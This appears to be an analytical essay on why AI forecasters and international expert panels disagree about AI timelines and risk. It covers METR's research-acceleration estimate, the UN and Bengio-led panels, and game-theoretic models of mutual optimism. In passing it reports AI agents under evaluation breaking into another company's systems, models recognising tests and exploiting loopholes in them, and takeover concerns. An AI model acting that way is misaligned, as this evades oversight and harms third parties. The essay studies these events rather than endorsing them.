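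On November 10, 2026, the day the *AI 2027* team published its newest forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan of the other school published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper announced a new research organization. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will determine how fast society changes. They sort opinion by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between an ability and its effects. They say many chief executives of AI companies, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, take only the potential seriously, while defenders of existing institutions tend to take only the bottlenecks seriously. For example, an enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and someone else may answer that clinical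 trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask whether the trials could be made faster.

In 2025 they had said that they seldom discussed AI improving itself because they didn't think it would lead to superintelligence. Now the first question on their research agenda was how to measure progress toward it. But they gave no dates, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts can't be calculated. On the evidence available, the *AI 2027* forecasters moved toward the other group in 2025 and away from it in 2026, while the other group stayed roughly where it was.

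### The mathematical results

Ten days after both posts, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of many such results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

These results are awkward for both groups, whose joint article predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". The prediction may still be technically correct, since Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way and mathematics is arguably not a science. But the proof came more than two years before that date, and it weakens a forecast the groups shared rather than one they disagreed about.

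Each group's earlier writing suggests how it would interpret the proof. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Few tasks are easier to verify than a proof that a computer can check line by line, so they can accept the result and still doubt that AI could run a hospital, or even choose a good research question. The *AI 2027* team's model gives a large role to "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Finding a proof that mathematicians had sought since 1859 seems to require a lot of this taste, and AI research also has many goals that a computer can score.

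The two interpretations rest on different beliefs about whether skill at verifiable problems carries over to problems where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Jern and colleagues showed that background beliefs like these can lead two reasonable people to interpret the same fact differently. More theorems will do little to resolve the disagreement. Good AI research in fields without automatic checking, or a long failure to produce any, would be more informative.

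### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Evidence on this question should be more useful, because the feedback loop in *AI 2027* can't work without such a speed-up. METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's main index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

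In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this the biggest reason for their new forecast. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of their scenario. (On a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.74 accounts for 80% of a doubling, and a factor of about 1.15 accounts for the rest.) Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

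Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. The February date deserves the least trust, because it comes from the least likely futures in a model that had just failed badly, for reasons they were still trying to work out.

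Some people outside the team also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, later argued that people were updating too quickly. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied whether AI is automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time mostly doubt the next step, because they think AI that is superb at AI research would still lack data from other fields. METR's report contains no evidence about that, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

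Suppose Hana and Ivan both think there is a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. If that happens, Hana thinks there is an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2030, while Ivan thinks there is only a 5% chance because he expects bottlenecks. If it doesn't, both put the chance at zero. Their overall forecasts for superintelligence by 2030 are therefore 40% and 2.5%. Then a report convinces both of them that automation by 2028 is 90% likely, which raises Hana's forecast to 72% and Ivan's to 4.5%. They interpreted the report identically, but the gap between their forecasts grew from 37.5 percentage points to 67.5.

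Kapoor and colleagues can accept METR's figure for another reason, since it concerns well-specified tasks, the side of their "chasm" where they already expected rapid progress. On open-ended tasks, they had AI agents conduct research and write papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a related test by Epoch AI, in which agents tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper they had not seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

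These tests are compatible with METR's estimate, because AI that can't complete a research project alone may still help a company's researchers complete theirs much faster. But the tests are relevant to whether AI could soon replace those researchers, as the *AI 2027* team expects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing. This is evidence against an obstacle inside the company, but Narayanan and Kapoor mainly expect obstacles outside it.

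Google DeepMind's results were different. Its own index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate with no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Forecasters who expect bottlenecks can treat DeepMind as the normal case and Anthropic as the exception, while those who expect an explosion can reply that DeepMind is merely behind. The company's own account is also unsettled, since in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported.

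METR's analysis is similarly ambiguous. Its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so most readers had to form an opinion without it. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which depended on redacted material.

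Each school had METR's conclusion but only a minority of the best evidence for it, so the two were not really reading the same results. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that a conclusion can in theory be enough without the evidence, but only for someone who knows how the other person turns evidence into an estimate. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A reader who might have interpreted the evidence differently can't tell from a figure of "about twice as fast" what she would have concluded, so she can only decide how far to trust METR.

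An earlier case suggests how much a summary can leave out. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement was not false, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

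Both schools had said in their joint article that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that companies should quickly share information about trends in AI's abilities with the public. Anthropic may still have a good reason for withholding this evidence, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could bring about the race that both schools fear. Rival governments would have even stronger reasons to keep such evidence from each other.

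### Odds on an Olympiad medal

Two people with opposed views of AI once found a near-term question on which their forecasts differed. In late 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training AI on human feedback, was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expected AI to become powerful fairly smoothly, with large effects on the economy along the way. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps that earlier trends would not reveal. To test their views, they estimated the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

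In a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Yudkowsky would get "1 bit" of credit, a likelihood ratio of two. Christiano added that he would update less if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problem.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, solving all but the hardest of the six problems. Anyone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should then have favored Yudkowsky by two to one. This is a real but small difference, and both forecasters, like the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, had thought the medal unlikely. The result also showed little about how AI becomes powerful, because steady improvement that was faster than Christiano expected would have produced the same medal as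 a sudden jump.

Unlike most such disputes, the exchange produced a result that was hard to reinterpret afterward, because Christiano had stated in advance what he would conclude from it. This also limited how much anyone could claim from the result. But the exchange took almost four years to yield one bit of evidence. Shifting someone from 10 to 1 against a view to 10 to 1 in favor would take about seven such bits, all pointing the same way.

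By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz, he thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause in development. Mowshowitz lists these predictions among the prominent reactions to METR's report, so events since the medal may have influenced Christiano more than the medal did.

### Which premises people dispute

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how AI develops, not about whether a takeover would be bad. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of arguments. They used AI models to analyze 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests have included many prominent AI researchers and executives. The models broke each guest's argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then paired optimistic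 arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for contradictions between their premises. A contradiction counted as a "root" if resolving the others would not remove it.

On existential risk, 7,477 pairs of arguments contained at least one such contradiction. These are the average shares for those pairs:

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
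| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests often cited facts but seldom disputed each other's. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, with good AI systems containing the bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure. In arguments about jobs, almost half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where guests disputed whether a relationship with a machine can be genuine, but the difference was not statistically significant.

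A text can hide conflicts over values, because speakers leave unsaid what seems obvious to them. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, which made up 42.5% of the premises about values. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. The results still depend on AI models' judgment of what people meant, and on guests who chose their words for an audience. But Rosenberg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after skeptics and concerned forecasters spent weeks in discussion. daily.dev's summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's guide also attributes the dispute with *AI 2027* to different assumptions about causes.

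Koçak and colleagues are hopeful about convergence because evidence can correct a forecast and research can test a causal claim, while a conflict of values may need negotiation. That is true in principle, but LeCun and Yampolskiy's causal question of whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure of AI could be tested directly only if such a failure happened.

### A talk that moved newcomers

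Most research on these disputes concerns people who already know the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of a mixed audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that AI trained on human writing may understand human values better. Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

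| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Nine of the people who knew a little changed their answers, all of them upward. If up and down had been equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 512. Only two experts changed their answers, too few to show that the event made experts less worried.

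Bayesians would respond in much this way. An argument is new evidence only to someone who hasn't heard it, so people who already knew the arguments had little reason to change their estimates. But the groups had started with similar estimates, and afterward the people less familiar with the arguments gave higher ones, so the shared event created a disagreement between the groups.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Some people may have felt pressure to give a higher number, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the event. People whose minds the talk had just changed might have underrated how much they knew beforehand, which would make newcomers look more persuadable than they were. Asking about familiarity before the talk and adding a second event with a skeptical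 speaker would show whether newcomers respond to good arguments or simply to the first ones they hear.

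## International expert panels on AI

Governments have set up bodies in which scientists from many countries, including the United States and China, assess the evidence on AI together. These scientists have agreed on hundreds of pages about what AI can do and what could go wrong, but they have agreed on almost no probabilities.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The first of these projects began at the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there asked for a scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK appointed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

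The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Each country that attended the summit nominates an adviser. Researchers selected by Bengio write the text, and the advisers comment on drafts. Bengio and his staff try to bring the advisers to a consensus, but he has the final say on everything, including the wording. An adviser who still disagrees with a near-final draft can have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments therefore have no veto, whereas in the UN's climate panel they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

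Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar process for the second edition. Twenty-nine countries, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the content.

Many Americans worked on the second edition anyway, and its senior advisers included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. People from both schools of thought on how fast AI will change the world also worked on it. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani helped to write it, Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reviewed it informally. Nine months after it appeared, the two schools' forecasts were probably further apart than before.

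### Scenarios without odds

In the 2025 edition, Bengio's team wrote that experts variously thought AI's abilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. For the 2026 edition, they replaced these three possibilities with four scenarios that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had developed:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
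| Progress stalls | Tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The work of a useful assistant, including simple errands online | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month | The doubling of chips' computing power every two years |
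| Progress accelerates | Mental work as well as people do it, or better | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios are much more specific than "slowly" and "rapidly", so people could check in 2030 which came closest. But Bengio and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. They consider all four plausible and report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

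Experts can accept that statement and still disagree widely. Suppose an expert calls a scenario plausible if she gives it a probability of at least 5%. Lena could give 85% to accelerating progress and 5% to each of the other scenarios, while Marco gives accelerating progress 5%. Both could sign the statement, although Lena's odds on that scenario are about 108 times Marco's.

The few probabilities in the 2026 edition come from other people's research. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Another estimate, which assumed that AI would come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects, was 18%. This was presumably the superforecasters' figure, since Bengio and colleagues describe it as an increase and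 the experts' median was already 20%.

Neither edition gives a probability, or even a range, for loss of control. In 2025, Bengio's team wrote that expert opinion on its likelihood in the next several years varied greatly. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the consequences could be so severe. The 2026 edition also says that opinion varies greatly, but it drops the group who think loss of control is likely and mentions only those who find it implausible and those who find it likely enough to deserve attention. The published text doesn't show whether an adviser asked for this change or the writers were just being brief.

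The evidence changed more than the description of expert opinion did. By 2026, AI models were more often recognizing when they were being tested and finding loopholes in the tests. The phrase "varies greatly" is too vague to show whether this evidence changed how divided experts were. It would be true if their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 25%, and still true if the highest fell to 10%.

Bengio and colleagues identify three sources of disagreement among the contributors: their expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Someone could turn each of these into cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a contributor's forecast, and ask the contributors for forecasts conditional on each answer, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its skeptics and concerned participants in 2023.

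### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Trump administration had told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, whereas China wanted the UN to have a leading role in governing it.

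The United Nations panel on AI includes two Americans and two Chinese scientists. According to the United Nations, the Secretary-General proposed the 40 candidates, and they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair the panel. It can assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it can't recommend policies or examine military uses.

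By December 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a preliminary report and one shorter brief. In the preliminary report, published in July, the panel (2026) claims a "broad consensus" among its members but does not expect any of them to endorse every point, so it is hard to tell which points a particular member rejects.

The panel describes the future of AI as a single sequence rather than several alternatives. In the short term, AI agents begin to handle real tasks. In the medium term, networks of agents work together and AI merges with robotics. In the long term, agents improve themselves and progress accelerates exponentially. The panel gives no dates or probabilities for these stages, so people with very different forecasts could accept them. In the 2023 study, the two groups' median dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the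 future were about 400 years apart, and "long-term" could cover both.

The panel cites published estimates of AI's economic effects that differ widely. The most cautious forecast is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% over ten years. In a scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold. The panel gives no comparable range for loss of control, but it warns that the risk grows as AI systems gain more autonomy and that scientists cannot guarantee these systems will follow instructions.

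In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had long warned about the combination of a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and the panel found all three in the incident. It did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat its uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This position is careful, but it leaves governments to estimate the probability of a severe loss of control themselves.

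### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have gone further in a more informal setting, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Bengio, Yao, Zhang and the US-based computer scientist Stuart Russell. They sign joint statements in their own names, without needing their governments' approval.

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross:

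- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines

In Venice that September, participants called on countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that AI might soon surpass human intelligence and that nobody had a reliable way to control such systems.

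These are strong statements for scientists from rival countries to sign together, but they contain no numerical forecast. In Beijing, the closest the scientists came to one was a warning that unsafe AI might bring catastrophic or even existential risks within their lifetimes. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could sign that warning alongside someone who puts it at 50%.

People who agree on a red line may also disagree about what to conclude if AI crosses it. The 2023 participants disagreed about what it would mean if evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, abilities that overlap with the first two red lines.

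### Agreed wording and agreed probabilities

When experts sign a statement that AI "may" cause a catastrophe, the only thing that becomes common knowledge is that none of them considers a catastrophe impossible. Even the median skeptic in the 2023 study could have signed such a statement. The experts have not agreed to disagree in Aumann's sense, because they haven't told each other their probability estimates.

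A list of dangers can still be enough for some decisions. A homeowner who sees a one in a thousand chance of a fire this year and a neighbor who sees a one in twenty chance may both buy a smoke alarm, but they are less likely to agree about rebuilding in brick. Similarly, experts with very different forecasts can all support incident reporting or independent tests of AI, which cost relatively little. Their differences matter much more for a proposal to halt AI development for years.

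The panels could measure these differences and still publish agreed texts. Each member could privately give a probability for a few precisely defined events, and the panel could publish the spread of answers without names. If Chinese and American members gave similar answers, their governments would learn something they couldn't learn from an agreed text. Members might worry about how their governments would react to the numbers, especially since a panel has only two members from each of those countries, which would make their answers easier to identify. This would be less of a problem for the Safety Report, which has more than 100 contributors.

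### What panels can achieve

Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said in a United Nations announcement that the July report puts the effects of AI on unequal societies into "a shared scientific language for the first time". A shared vocabulary would help, because forecasters often disagree about what a question means, but the two panels still define "loss of control" differently. Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that AI operates outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applies the term whenever humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. A brief failure to stop an AI agent could meet the UN definition but fall far short of Bengio and colleagues' definition. An expert with the same expectations about AI could therefore give the two panels very different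 probabilities.

The two panels have come closer to agreeing on measurements. Both use METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete, and both report scores on many of the same tests. Governments that distrust each other can at least look at the same trend. However, the UN panel points out that AI companies design most safety tests of their own systems and largely choose which results government experts see. Agreement on how to measure AI is less useful if only one country's companies have the measurements.

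Panels may also reduce suspicion. In *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration*, Chatham House (2024) argued that direct work between scientists could make international talks about AI safety less political. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, likewise regard a shared picture of the evidence as an important first step toward collective action, based on experience with problems such as climate change. There are small signs of this with AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, covered the July report in *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) and quoted Bengio's warning that science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI. Chinese and American officials could therefore read the same warning from a body that includes scientists from both countries. The American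 vote against the panel is a reason to doubt that this will make either government trust the other more.

### Consent, influence and delay

A panel that needs broad support may weaken its wording to get it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed letting an advisory council change the wording of the UN panel's reports by a two-thirds majority, with dissenting opinions noted, to encourage political buy-in. The UN did not adopt this power, and its officials neither review nor approve the panel's findings. But the panel's 40 members still need wording that most of them can accept, and "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" is easier to accept than a number. This is only indirect evidence of weakening, because we would need earlier drafts to see what the members removed.

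Governments have a clearer influence over who takes part and what they may study. Some of the Safety Report's advisers are officials, such as Canada's chief science adviser. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the UN panel's scope, and the panel concluded that it also had to leave out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Rival governments therefore get no advice from the panel on some of the uses of AI they are most likely to fear from each other.

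Other critics doubt the UN panel's neutrality. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio called for advanced AI to be licensed two days after the panel released its brief. A government that opposes licensing may find it harder to see him as a neutral judge of the evidence.

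Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a failure to align a model, when the company's poor oversight was to blame. The panel did call neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it considered the agents' own goals the more serious concern. Readers who agree on what happened can still disagree about what it implies for future AI, depending on whether they think better-run companies could have prevented the incident.

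The two panels are also not fully independent of each other. Bengio leads both, at least two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups.

Finally, AI can change faster than a panel can publish. OpenAI announced striking results from its o3 model after the 2025 Safety Report was written, so Bengio added a note about them. His team then issued shorter updates in October and November 2025, but the second edition, published in February 2026, also dated quickly. It included the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast of FrontierMath scores in 2030. By July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had reported a score above that forecast, though possibly on a somewhat different set of problems.

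The second edition's figures from METR also soon went out of date. The edition reported that AI could complete software tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time, and that this length was doubling every seven months. In May, three months after the edition appeared, METR reported a length of 3 hours 6 minutes. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about 18 months.

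## What rival states would need from a shared forecast

Scientists on the international panels have agreed on descriptions of AI's dangers but on almost no probabilities. Rival governments may not need full agreement to make a deal about AI. Their forecasts can differ, as long as they aren't so far apart that each state would rather take its chances in a contest.

### How optimism can rule out a deal

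War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should both do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the outcome a war would produce. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to. He imagined two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with equal chances of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, both think fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 can give them both that much.

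This is an extreme case of mutual optimism, in which each of two rivals expects to do better in a contest than the other expects it to. The same reasoning applies to contests short of war. If two states are racing to build more advanced AI, the downsides include the money they spend and the accidents they risk.

Suppose states A and B are competing for something worth 100 points (the numbers are illustrative). A expects to win 70% of it in a contest, and B expects to win 60%. Each would also lose 10 points by going through with the contest, so A won't accept a deal that gives it less than 60, and B won't accept less than 50. These minimums add up to 110, so no division of the 100 points would satisfy both.

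In general, a deal is possible only if

A's expected share + B's expected share − 100 ≤ A's costs + B's costs

The left side is their excess optimism. Here it is 30 points, while the total costs are 20. The table shows what happens if A and B partly converge:

| Share of the excess closed | Excess optimism left | Least the two would accept in total | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 110 | No |
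| 5% | 28.5 | 108.5 | No |
| 20% | 24 | 104 | No |
| One third | 20 | 100 | Just |
| Half | 15 | 95 | Yes, with 5 points to spare |

A and B therefore don't need to agree fully. Once they have closed a third of the excess, A might put its chance of winning at 65% and B might put its own at 55%. They still disagree by 20 points, but both can accept a division of 55 to 45. If they close less than a third, no division is acceptable to both. In the 2023 collaboration between skeptics and concerned forecasters, the best crux for a typical pair would have removed about 5% of their disagreement, and the gap between the two groups' medians fell by 20% in eight weeks. Those figures concern existential catastrophe, so they don't apply directly to forecasts of who would win a contest. But if A and B converged by either amount, they still couldn't reach a deal.

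A and B could also reach a deal if they came to fear the contest more. If each expected to lose 15 points by racing rather than 10, because the race might end in disaster, their combined losses would rise to 30 and a deal would become just possible, even if neither had changed its mind about who was likely to win. They wouldn't have to agree about the danger either, since losses of 25 and 5 would have the same effect. So evidence that alarms one state much more than the other can make a deal possible even while it widens their disagreement about the danger.

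### Whether rational rivals can disagree

Fearon considered three reasons why two states might have conflicting expectations about a war. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, such as national pride. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. Each side may also have private information, or evidence the other lacks. He argued that only private information could make fully rational states disagree. Following Harsanyi, he held that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, and he cited Aumann's theorem as an implication of this view.

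Private information alone doesn't explain why states fight, because leaders know that the other side has secrets too. Both sides could gain by comparing what they know, which would reveal the deals that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that they don't do this because states have reasons to mislead each other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide it so that the enemy doesn't prepare.

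His main example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and they knew how much their own army had improved. If they had simply announced this, the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and revealing their plans would have made the plans less likely to work. A government that publishes an alarming forecast about AI faces a similar problem, because its rival may suspect that the forecast is meant to slow the rival down.

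The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner argued in 2000 that experts with identical data still make different forecasts, so states do not need secrets to disagree. Smith and Stam (2006) likewise defended a model of war in which two nations start with different prior beliefs about who would win, against Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay's objection that it departed unnecessarily from the usual assumption of a common prior. Critics of such models also worry that one can explain any war by choosing suitable priors.

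The studies of AI forecasters support Kirshner, Smith and Stam. The participants in 2023 had access to the same material and little reason to mislead each other, yet they ended about 20 points apart. Fearon could call this bounded rationality, his term for disagreement that arises because people differ in how well they handle complexity. He considered such disagreement entirely plausible, so part of the dispute is about what to call rational. But the cause matters in practice, because sharing intelligence should bring two states closer together if secrets keep them apart, but may not if they have different priors or interpret the evidence differently.

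### The theorem against mutual optimism

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) uses an argument like Aumann's to challenge the idea that mutual optimism causes war. It proves that rational states with a common prior never go to war out of mutual optimism if both sides know that war is wasteful, war happens only when both prefer it to a settlement, and it is common knowledge on the eve of war that they are about to fight.

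In a simplified version of the reasoning, using the earlier numbers, suppose the settlement gives A 55 points and B 45, and it is common knowledge that both would rather fight. Their common knowledge narrows the possible states of the world to a certain block. Whatever A has privately learned within that block, it expects more than 55 points from fighting, so its average over the whole block is above 55. By the same reasoning, B's average is above 45, so the two averages add up to more than 100. But A and B share a prior, so they weight the states identically, and fighting leaves them a total of only 80 points in any state. The two averages must therefore add up to 80, which is a contradiction.

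A state should lower its estimate of its own chances of winning when its rival is willing to fight. The rival can see its own forces, so its willingness suggests they are probably better than the state thought.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that Fey and Ramsay had left out how crises lead to war. In Fey and Ramsay's proof, either side can avoid war by accepting a settlement whose terms do not depend on how either side behaves in the crisis. But in most crises, one side makes a demand without knowing whether the other will fight over it. A larger demand wins more if the other side gives in, but is more likely to start a war.

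For example, suppose A and B both start out thinking there is a 25% chance that B is strong and would win 60 of the 100 points at stake in a war, and a 75% chance that B is weak and would win 30. B then learns which it is, and A does not. Each side still loses 10 points by fighting. A can offer B 50 points, which even a strong B will accept, and keep 50. Or it can offer 20, which only a weak B will accept. The low offer gives A a 75% chance of keeping 80 and a 25% chance of a war that leaves it with 30, for an average of 67.5. A rational A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a one in four chance of war.

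If B is strong, it expects to win 60%, while A expects 62.5%. Their excess optimism is 22.5 points, more than the total costs, although they began with the same prior. Fey and Ramsay's proof does not apply because when A makes its offer, it doesn't know that B will fight. B can't prevent the war by announcing its strength, since a weak B would say the same thing to get 50 points. It could try to prove its strength by doing something that a weak state would find too risky, such as mobilizing troops. Slantchev and Tarar consider this signaling the second route from optimism to war, because the signal can start the fighting.

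In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay examined models in which either side can start a war. They concluded that mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for war. Fearon had already shown that two states can agree completely about who would win and still fight because one misjudges how much the other is willing to suffer.

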